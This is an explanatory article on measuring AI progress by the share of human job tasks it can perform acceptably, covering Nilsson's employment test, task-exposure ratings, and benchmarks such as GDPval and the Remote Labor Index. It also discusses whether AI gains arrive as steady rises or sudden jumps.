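# Measuring AI progress by the human tasks it can take over, and whether the gains last

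## What does it mean to measure AI by the tasks it can take over?

One way to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to divide paid work into tasks and count the tasks a machine could do to an acceptable standard. Economists use such counts to study which occupations AI might affect, and some AI companies and forecasters define advanced AI in these terms. Alternatives include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and tests of general mental abilities such as memory and reasoning.

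### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of AI's early leaders, proposed a well-known early version of this measure in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", a 2005 article for *AI Magazine*. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person, with an "employment test". Programs pass this test if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress toward passing is "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", a line Nilsson (2010) repeated in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*.

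Nilsson meant jobs of every kind. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, reproduces his sample of 22, which includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. The sample came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs according to his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and he replied, "After all, humans do all of those things."

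Further on, Nilsson loosened the requirement. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the change: instead of actually automating the jobs, it is enough to "test whether or not we have the capability to automate them". Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did, and nobody can observe a machine taking over a job that no longer exists. In his later book, he kept the weaker requirement, writing that human-level AI implies at least knowing how to build machines that do what employers now pay people to do.

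A hotel might keep its human receptionist because guests prefer one or because wages are low, and that choice counts against AI only under the stricter wording. The drawback of the looser wording is that employers' hiring decisions can no longer serve as the measure, so somebody has to devise a test of the capability. MIRI suggested a vocational exam for each job on an agreed list, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence.

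The idea appealed partly because the Turing test had fallen out of favour. In 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test had become a burden to the field and belonged in the history books. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Nilsson cared whether a system could do the useful things people do, not whether it could fool people into thinking it was human. Milestones that AI researchers picked for themselves also had a poor record. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, it could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. Nobody designed the job of a paralegal with computers in mind, so using it as a test makes it harder to mistake a trick for a general advance.

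A fraction also allows for partial success and avoids an argument about what intelligence is. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's goal for the second reason in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They were trying to draw a roadmap for the field, but judged that human intelligence varies too much for any comprehensive fine-grained measure, and Nilsson's goal was the best they could agree on.

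The fraction measures the share of jobs that AI can do, and a thousand single-purpose programs could in principle cover a thousand jobs. Nilsson argued instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the jobs, but his fraction alone cannot distinguish one such system from many specialised programs. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises another objection, that the test counts visible, paid jobs and ignores the unpaid and unnoticed contributions of digital labour.

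Some of the most influential definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, descend from Nilsson's proposal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a higher bar than Nilsson, who required only acceptable work, and the word "most" turns his sliding scale into a threshold. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles focus less on AGI and more on AI as a tool already changing work and education.

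Small differences in the wording of such definitions matter a great deal. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same surveys give full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116. These forecasts predate the advances of 2026, so the dates themselves deserve little trust, but the 69-year gap is still striking because a reader could easily take the two descriptions for the same event. Aguilera Briones also uses several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds under performance-based definitions, but it can't be judged under economic ones without evidence that AI is actually substituting for labour.

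### One paralegal's week

A paralegal does supporting legal work under a lawyer's supervision. Picture one in a firm that handles lawsuits, with a forty-hour week (the hours are invented):

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Sorting and indexing documents from the other side | 10 |
| Summarising depositions (transcripts of sworn testimony) | 8 |
| Drafting routine letters and motions | 7 |
| Talking to clients and witnesses | 6 |
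| Checking citations | 5 |
| Filing papers and tracking deadlines | 4 |

Each row is a *task*, a unit of work that is smaller than a job and has a recognisable result. A *job* is a bundle of tasks, together with the work of coordinating them. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, describes hundreds of jobs as lists of tasks.

If the firm's AI system summarises a deposition and the lawyer uses the summary after glancing over it, that is *substitution*, meaning the output goes into use without a person doing or redoing the work, though someone may check it briefly. If the system drafts a motion and the paralegal rewrites half of it before it goes out, that is *augmentation*, meaning the AI helps but a person still does or substantially revises the work. Whether a use counts as substitution or augmentation depends on the required standard as much as on the system. A summary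 that a trial team has to rewrite may be substitution for a firm that only needs to decide whom to call next. *Task substitutability* is the degree to which AI could replace human work on a task at an acceptable standard, so a figure for it means little until someone has specified what is acceptable and to whom.

Even then, the result depends on whether we count tasks or hours. If AI can substitute for the paralegal only on indexing and summaries, it covers two of the six tasks (33%) but 18 of the week's 40 hours (45%).

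*Capability* is what a system can do when someone tests it. *Adoption* is what people and firms use it for. The paralegal's firm may have a system that writes excellent summaries but forbid its use because the transcripts are confidential, in which case capability is high and adoption is zero. Firms also buy and use systems for work the systems get wrong, such as citations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction when it says that a system with AGI-level performance inside the laboratory that built it might stay out of wide use for some time, for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons.

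Researchers have tried to measure both what AI is used for and what it could do. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, find problems with using either measure to guide decisions about deployment. Records of use cover only what today's systems already do. Expert judgements of what AI could do are unreliable because the systems are opaque and unlike people, and these judgements go out of date with each new model. They propose asking workers which mental capacities a task draws on, since these change slowly, and separately measuring the AI on the same capacities.

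The *success rate* is the share of attempts that meet a stated standard. If the system summarises a hundred depositions and the lawyer would accept ninety, its success rate is 90%.

### Which tasks, how reliably, and for how long

"AI can now do a paralegal's summaries" may mean that it has done some, that it does them reliably, or that a law firm can count on it when planning next year's work. People often treat these claims as the same, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

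One question is which tasks AI can do. A single good summary shows that summarizing is within reach, which may be news if no system could do it a year earlier. Nilsson's fraction, in its looser form, answers this question and relies on the word "acceptably" to cover everything else.

A 90% success rate is much more useful to the firm if it can predict which summaries will be bad. Suppose the hundred summaries were really ten depositions with ten attempts at each. The system might fail every time on one deposition, in which the lawyers keep talking over one another, and succeed every time on the other nine. Or it might fail once in ten attempts on every deposition, for no visible reason. If only the crosstalk causes trouble, the paralegal can take those transcripts and the lawyer can use the other summaries after a glance. If any summary might be the bad one, somebody has to check them all.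 Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with systematic failures is substantially more deployable than a stronger one whose failures nobody can foresee. Variation between attempts is not rare. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, particularly a complex one with several steps.

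Nilsson's employment test doesn't specify how long a system must remain able to do a job. But in 1996 he had challenged the field to build an errand-running robot for an ordinary office building, and he recalls requiring it to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. For today's systems, which their makers replace every few months, "lasting" can mean several things.

It can mean *persistence*, which is whether an ability, once shown, is still there in later versions, on fresh tests and in use. If a system summarised court transcripts well in a spring trial, persistence means that it still does so in the autumn, with transcripts from a different court and a busy lawyer giving the instructions. A system can fail this test without having got worse. If the trial transcripts, or close copies of them, were in its training data, the spring score was too high.

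Saying that the gains last can mean that the *trend* continues. Suppose the share of a paralegal's hours that AI can cover has risen by five percentage points every six months. Whether it keeps rising at that pace depends on abilities AI does not have yet, so the rise could slow or stop even if AI keeps every ability it has now.

*Regression*, unrelated here to the statistical method of the same name, is the loss of an ability that an earlier version had. An upgrade can raise the average score and still cause regressions. If the old version gets 60 items right on a 100-item test and the new one gets 70, the new version may have gained 15 items and lost 5. Each of those 5 is a *negative flip*, an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A firm whose work resembles those 5 items is worse off after the upgrade, even though the overall score rose.

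### Must the machine do the human's task?

In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a list of human tasks is a sensible standard for a machine. He argues that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. His example is the word processor, which largely displaced typists although it could not feed paper, change a ribbon or give a frank opinion of a letter. Employers compared typists by speed and errors per page, but neither measure is useful for judging word-processing software. On this view, comparing AI with human abilities may be entirely irrelevant to how useful it will be or how far it will replace workers.

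The usual reply is that the measure concerns the result of the work, not the method. The machine need not change a typewriter ribbon as long as it produces a clean letter. Nilsson's wording already suggests this, since a job is "acceptably performed" when someone accepts its output. Burnell and colleagues' scheme for mental abilities likewise covers what a system accomplishes and leaves open how it does so.

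That answers part of the objection, because it shows that AI doesn't have to imitate people for its progress to count. But the typist example is still a problem. The word processor did not produce a clean letter by itself. It made corrections easy, so people who used to dictate or write by hand began to type. By the definition of substitution above, the software substituted for very little typing, and even a careful measurement of its task substitutability would not have predicted what was about to happen to typists.

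The paralegal's ten hours of indexing could also become unnecessary. An index helps a person find the right document later. If the lawyer can get the document by asking an AI system, nobody needs the index, and a test of how well AI compiles one measures the wrong thing. The test could define the result more broadly, as "the lawyer finds the document". Broader results are more likely to stay valid when the process changes, but they are harder to score and less like the tasks workers would recognise as their own. Probably no level of description avoids both problems, so the share of tasks AI can take over describes what it can do within work as people now organise it, and is a much poorer guide to how they will organise it in future.

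Davis's chapter dates from the period of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and later systems no longer make many of the mistakes it lists, but its advice on testing is still sound. Davis accepts testing AI on tasks but criticizes the use of exams written for people. Such exams test what varies between candidates and not the common sense that people are assumed to have, so an employer learns much less from a machine's pass than from a person's. That counts against MIRI's proposal to use vocational exams for the employment test. Davis puts most trust in tests of how well an AI does one clearly specified task in an actual workplace, where the material includes flawed data and unusual cases. The paralegal's firm, for example, would have the AI summarize the firm's own depositions, including those with misspelled names, and a lawyer would decide which summaries are fit to use.

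## How is the share of human tasks that AI can do worked out?

To estimate the share of all human work that AI can do, researchers list the tasks, decide what counts as acceptable work, rate or test the AI on each task, give each task a weight, and add up the results. They make choices at every step, which helps explain how OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 could score 71% on one test of paid work and 2.5% on another.

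### From a list of tasks to a percentage

The list of tasks usually comes from O*NET. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, count 19,281 tasks across nearly 900 occupations, or about twenty per occupation. Many of these tasks combine several kinds of work. Preparing tax returns, for example, is listed as one task, but it involves collecting a client's papers, calculating taxable income, entering figures, talking to the client and authorising the return. If an AI system can do the calculations but has no authority to authorise the return, a yes or no answer to whether it can do the task is close to arbitrary.

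Some researchers think O*NET is the wrong place to start. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect AI revenue to concentrate at first in a few fields. Their benchmark, *GDPx*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, tests models on chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight other fields, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. The benchmark may be a good way to compare models, but its scores don't measure the share of ordinary work AI can do, because the researchers hand-picked the fields.

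The standard of acceptable work can be lenient (the AI halves the time a person needs) or strict (a client would pay for the result as it stands). Then come the weights. Take an invented job of 40 hours a week in which AI can do the drafting and the filing to the required standard but not the meetings:

| Task | Hours | Value per hour | Value per week | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 20 | $30 | $600 | Yes |
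| Meetings | 15 | $80 | $1,200 | No |
| Filing | 5 | $20 | $100 | Yes |

AI can do two of the three tasks (67%), which take 25 of the 40 hours (62.5%) but account for only $700 of the $1,900 in pay (37%). All three percentages are correct, and a headline could use any of them. If AI could do only the meetings, the order would reverse, to 33% of tasks, 37.5% of hours and 63% of pay.

The pay figure is the hardest to get, because employers pay by the hour or the month and seldom put a price on each task. In *GDPval*, a test of paid work from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) value each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. Within one occupation, this gives the same result as counting hours, because every hour is valued at the same wage. Valuing an hour of meetings at $80 and an hour of filing at $20 would require an estimate of what the employer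 would pay for each separately.

Dominski and colleagues found that their scores were nearly identical whether they weighted an occupation's tasks by importance, by frequency, by the share of workers who do them, or not at all. I would expect the weights to matter more for the invented job, because it has only three tasks and AI fails at the expensive one. With twenty tasks and weights that have little to do with which tasks AI can do, the differences mostly cancel out.

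### Ratings without a test

The easiest way to fill in the "Can AI do it?" column is to ask people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed attempts to do this up to 2023. The best known is by Frey and Osborne, who in 2013 asked AI researchers whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They fitted a statistical model to the answers, using nine O*NET variables for things machines were bad at, such as handling objects, originality and dealing with people. They then applied the model to all the other occupations and estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation.

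Arntz and colleagues objected in 2016 that machines usually take over some tasks within an occupation and leave the rest. They combined Frey and Osborne's scores with a survey of what individual workers did, and found 9% of employment across OECD countries at high risk. The two studies covered different countries, but most of the drop from a half to 9% seems to come from looking at tasks instead of whole occupations.

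Eloundou and colleagues (2023) rated O*NET tasks by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least double the speed of each one. People with experience of these models and GPT-4 itself both rated the tasks, and their ratings agreed well. Economists call a task that passes a test like this *exposed*. Exposure in this sense includes tasks that AI helps people do faster, such as a paralegal drafting motions, as well as tasks that AI does in their place. Newspaper reports that use "exposed" to mean "replaceable" leave out this distinction.

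Felten and colleagues used a less direct method that avoids asking anyone about tasks. O*NET lists the abilities each occupation needs, such as understanding written text. Crowd workers judged which AI benchmarks bear on which abilities, so progress on a reading benchmark raises the score of every occupation that depends on reading. This way, nobody has to rate thousands of tasks again when a new model comes out. The weak point is the link between benchmarks and abilities. Epoch AI doubts that yes-or-no judgements about this link can represent the effect of AI progress well, and a model can do well on a reading benchmark and still misread a contract.

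Dominski and colleagues have the most detailed recent version. They split the O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks, about five for each task, and estimate what share of the task's time each subtask takes. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rate every subtask for a given stage of AI. The ratings produce three numbers for a task, each from 0 to 100:

- A, the percentage of the task's time that AI could save;
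- B, the time-weighted share of subtasks that AI could complete to a professional standard without a person;
- C, the time-weighted share on which a person keeps an advantage, for example because the work needs physical presence, trust or legal authority.

The exposure score is the average of A, B and 100 − C. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI could save 55% of the time a tax return takes (A). It could do the calculations and data entry alone, which take 40% of the time (B), while a person keeps the advantage in talking to the client and authorising the return, which take 25% (C). The score is (55 + 40 + 75) / 3, or about 57. This average hides the 40% that AI can complete by itself, which is the closest of the three figures to a measure of substitution.

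The average score across occupations rises from about 12 before generative AI to 27 for early chatbots, 36 for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and 45 for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Over that span, the score for computer programmers rose by 65 points and the score for dishwashers by 9. The scores come from language models that read a description of each stage of AI and judge what it could do, and no AI system is tested on the tasks themselves. For A and B, the models answer once for the technology alone and once allowing for costs, regulation and how firms are organised, and the more conservative answer counts. The score therefore slightly reflects barriers to adoption as well as capability.

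The three models used as raters also give scores at different levels, though they rank tasks in much the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. OpenAI's model gives the highest scores for the period before generative AI and the lowest for agents, and Anthropic's does the reverse. This matters little in a study that compares occupations with one another, as this one does, but an estimate of the share of work AI can do depends on how high the scores are.

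### How well have the ratings held up?

The share is worked out badly, or at least nobody could show otherwise in 2023. Epoch AI compared several ratings across the same occupations and found that AI-focused measures hardly agreed. The two closest, from Felten and colleagues and from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, shared only 8% of their variation. The others were not correlated. Perhaps each measures a different aspect of AI, in which case "exposure to AI" is not one quantity and a single percentage for it means little.

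Researchers rarely checked the ratings against real events. Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) looked at job advertisements and found that companies whose work was more exposed to AI hired more people for AI roles and fewer for the exposed roles. This held for three different ratings of exposure, though less firmly for one of them. The result gives some support to the general idea, but the three ratings barely correlate with one another, so it doesn't show which is right. Other researchers compared ratings with O*NET's record of how automated each job is. Ratings such as Frey and Osborne's predicted increases in automation, but not after the researchers accounted for facts like whether a machine sets the pace of the work, so the ratings may have been reflecting older kinds of automation.

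Better evidence now comes from Dominski and colleagues, who compared exposure scores with a survey that asks American workers whether they use generative AI in their jobs. Across 141 occupations, the rise in their score since before generative AI has a correlation of 0.71 with reported use, and Eloundou and colleagues' older rating does about as well at 0.73. People seem to use AI more in the occupations where it is rated as more able to help. But a survey of use can't show whether AI does those tasks acceptably, which requires giving it the work and checking the results.

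### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval measures the share of office tasks that AI can do. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the occupations whose workers earn the most in total, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation based on their own work, 1,320 in all. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a spreadsheet of prices. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

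For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better.

Work that loses on GDPval can still be usable. When additional experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the losing work bad or worse, including about 3% with errors that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. Some of the "acceptable" losses could count as substitution at a firm with modest requirements, and a win might not count if the firm has to spend a long time checking the work.

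Checking turns out to matter a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if a professional tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the whole job personally if it isn't good enough:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

GPT-5 took around 4 or 5 minutes per task and succeeded 39% of the time. Reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and a professional working alone took 404 minutes. Trying GPT-5 first would therefore take about 360 minutes on average, a saving of 11%. With the older GPT-4o, which had a 12.5% success rate, the professional would have been quicker working alone. The estimate probably understates the savings somewhat, since people get faster at reviewing and can often repair a draft instead of starting again. However, it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which would lower the savings.

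GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on unwritten knowledge. In the invented job above, it would test the drafting but not the meetings, which account for most of the pay. A score of 47.6% therefore applies only to a selection of self-contained digital tasks, and does not mean that AI can do 47.6% of the work in these 44 occupations.

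*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval by February 2026. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval has fallen short as an early warning of automation, because models matched the experts but the economy barely changed. I find this only half convincing. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so I would expect little economic effect for a while even if the scores were exactly right.

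### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from work that people had already sold. They recruited 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for $41 on average. After filtering these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The projects include animated advertisements, product designs, floor plans, games, audio mixing and data analysis. They took people 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5.

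Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the AI succeeded. To succeed, it has to fulfil the brief at least as well as the professional did, so that a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work. The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Almost half of all AI submissions were of poor quality, over a third were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Failures included a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

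The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, compared with 71% for the experts on GDPval. Agreement is easier when nearly all the work fails, so the higher figure may not mean the test is more reliable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as AI work gets better.

The Remote Labor Index provides a real example of how weighting changes the results, because each of its projects has an actual price. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2% of the total. Grok 4 ranked above GPT-5 by share of projects completed (2.1% against 1.7%) but below it by the value of those projects ($858 against $1,180).

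Scores have since risen fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. The same three models led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

Some of the rise comes from changes in how the agents were run. In 2025 the budget was $30 per project. By 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The budget rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety has not separated the effect of these changes from that of better models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ran in much the same set-up as Fable 5 and scored about half as much or less, so the model probably matters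 a good deal. Fable 5's larger budget may explain part of its lead.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. After it was tuned on older models, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, which AI agents are still weak at. An AI judge may be good enough to rank AI models, but not to estimate what share of the work they can do.

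### Why did the two tests give such different pictures?

Within a few weeks in late 2025, GDPval reported that AI was approaching the level of industry experts, and the Remote Labor Index reported that it could do almost no remote work. Differences between models do not explain the gap, because GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
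| Where the tasks come from | Experts wrote them, based on their own work | Freelancers had already done them for pay |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, 3D models, audio |
| What counts as success | Experts rate it level with a professional's work or better | At least as good as a professional's work, and a client would accept it |
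| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later top score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The gap probably has little to do with GDPval giving the AI more context. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed instructions with the "underspecified" descriptions that freelancers work from. But Mazeika and colleagues say that the brief and files in their own test came from the professional who did each project, and that these contain enough information to complete it. Brand and Burnham, who compared the two tests, also conclude that both supply everything the AI needs.

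Test tasks can differ from office work in how much context they provide and how much irrelevant material they include. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. Irrelevant material may be less of an obstacle. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks from the company Mercor, includes irrelevant files with each task. Brand and Burnham report a top score of 30% in February 2026, and Mercor listed 75.5% on its *APEX Benchmarks* page in September, but the test had been revised by then, which may explain some of the increase.

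The gap between the tests is hard to explain by project length, even though the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take people four times as long on average as the tasks in GDPval. Within GDPval, the models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But in the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety finds that success does not fall with length and, if anything, rises slightly. This result comes from 2026 models, because there were only about six successes to analyse in 2025. Current models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. The weak link between length and success is also a problem for *time horizons*, which describe an AI by the length of task it can complete.

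The kind of work probably matters most. The Remote Labor Index had to use projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening, so it leans heavily towards multimedia. GDPval leans towards research and writing. In 2025 AI was much better at producing a spreadsheet than a consistent 3D model of a house, and the few freelance projects it completed were mostly audio, image, writing and data jobs. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents were at a further disadvantage because they had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software.

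Both tests compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, but their standards of acceptance still differ. A GDPval expert only has to prefer one document to the other or call it a tie, and can forgive a gap if the rest is good. In the other test, the work has to be acceptable to a client, and a client who commissioned five animations and received four will not accept the project. Under this all-or-nothing standard, the AI is more likely to fail on work with more parts.

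Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work shows how much the answer depends on the standard used. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and scored the results on a rubric. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. AI can therefore do about two thirds of what this work requires but, as of November 2026, can't do the work to the standard expected of an employee. The rubric score is the more relevant result for judging how much AI can help staff, and the employee standard for judging whether it can replace them.

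### Records of what people use AI for

Researchers can also look at what people already use AI to do, rather than testing it. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by the O*NET task they most resemble and by how the person works with the model. Anthropic calls a conversation *automation* when the user hands over a task and takes the result, and *augmentation* when the user learns from the model, refines a draft with it or has it check something. In the first report, from February 2025, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation. In September 2025, automation made up 77% of use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

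Those groups differ largely because they reach the model in different ways. A company's program sends a document and receives a summary, often with nobody there to discuss it. A person who makes the same request in a chat window may ask for three rounds of changes. Claude could be equally good at summaries in both cases.

Anthropic's measure of automation also differs from substitution. A conversation shows what the user asked for and what the model produced, but usually not whether the user then discarded the result or spent an hour correcting it in another program. People also ask AI to do things it does badly, and sometimes don't notice the poor results. A task may be missing from the records because AI can't do it, the firm forbids using AI for it, or nobody has thought of trying.

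The records also weight tasks by the number of conversations, so a task that programmers bring to Claude ten times a day counts for more than one that an accountant brings once a quarter, even if the accountant's takes a week. One company's customers also aren't a representative sample of the workforce. The survey that Dominski and colleagues use is better in this respect, because it covers a representative sample of workers. In the average occupation, 45% of respondents used generative AI at work, with a range from 5% to 87% across occupations. But the survey records only whether people use AI, not how much of their work it does.

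Records of use are still the best source on how the work itself changes, which testing misses. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do. It finds that demand is shifting, that clients combine tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. A fixed list of 240 projects or 19,281 tasks will not reflect these changes until somebody revises it.

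### Rating abilities instead of tasks

The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that published Davis's chapter, has tried rating AI by its abilities instead of using lists of tasks. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in 2025, cover nine abilities, including language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, vision and manipulating objects. Each ability has a five-level scale, and the top level matches the full range of human ability. The OECD's experts placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Those ratings are now two years old, so they don't reliably describe current models.

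In the invented job, drafting depends mainly on language, while meetings also need social interaction. A profile of abilities would show why AI can do one and not the other, and it would still apply if the employer reorganised the job and the list of tasks went out of date. It also gives no percentage, which avoids disputes over how to weight the tasks. However, somebody still has to decide what level of language ability a particular draft needs. The OECD scales are broad, so an employer could know that a model is at level 3 in language and still not know whether to trust it with a contract.

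## Does AI improve on all tasks at once, or on one group after another?

AI has been improving at written work at about the same pace across most kinds of job, and whether a task takes a person ten minutes or a week. The main evidence comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of AI. Its researchers asked experienced workers to rate more than 60,000 AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The ratings show how average success rates change, but not whether AI also improves gradually on each task, which a worker with a particular set of tasks would want to know.

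### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, contrast two ways AI could get better at people's work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing at almost all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at almost all of them, but still fails at longer tasks. In a rising tide, success rates go up a little on all tasks. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, quotes Mertens's comparison with a beach, where a wave knocks a few people over but a tide rises around everyone.

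The researchers tell the two apart by how strongly AI's success depends on the time a task takes a person. They fit this curve to the ratings:

log-odds of success = α + β · log10(task time)

The odds are successes divided by failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean 50% success, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. α sets the overall level. β is the change in log-odds when a task takes ten times as long, so it is negative if AI does worse on longer tasks.

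The table shows two values of β for a hypothetical AI system that succeeds half the time on 100-minute tasks. Mertens and colleagues found −0.27 for ordinary written work and calculated −1.08 from METR's data. METR is a non-profit that times people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which AI succeeds half the time.

| Time a person needs | Steep curve (β = −1.08) | Flat curve (β = −0.27) |
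|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 75% | 57% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 minutes | 25% | 43% |
| 10,000 minutes | 10% | 37% |

Suppose a new model does as well on every task as the old one did on tasks a tenth as long. On the steep curve, AI's success rate on 1,000-minute tasks doubles from 25% to 50%. On the flat curve, it rises from 43% to 50%, and the success rate on ten-minute tasks rises by almost as much, from 57% to 63%.

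### How the workers rated the AI

The tasks come from O*NET. The researchers had GPT-4 screen 18,786 of them and kept the 63% on which it estimated that a text-only model would save more than a tenth of the working time. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each remaining task, each about 150 words or fewer and containing all the information needed to do it. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

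In one task, which takes about five minutes, a restaurant's till has failed and somebody has to write three bills for a table of five, with half-price starters before 6 p.m. and different taxes on food and alcohol. In another, which takes a week, a training specialist at a manufacturer designs a nine-month programme to prepare junior staff for leadership.

Mertens and colleagues collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people with at least six months' experience in each occupation. Each participant first confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then rated answers from five models and estimated how long the task would take. The researchers didn't tell participants that AI had written the answers. They threw out about 43% of the initial data, for reasons such as failed attention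 checks and implausible times, and collected replacements.

The ratings run from 1 to 9 and reflect how a manager would see the answer. A 7 means the answer is usable without edits and minimally sufficient, an 8 means average quality for a worker, and a 9 means superior quality. One model's answer to the restaurant task charged two of the bills $6 each for half a plate of calamari, when the whole plate cost $6 after the discount. The participant marked the answer down for factual errors.

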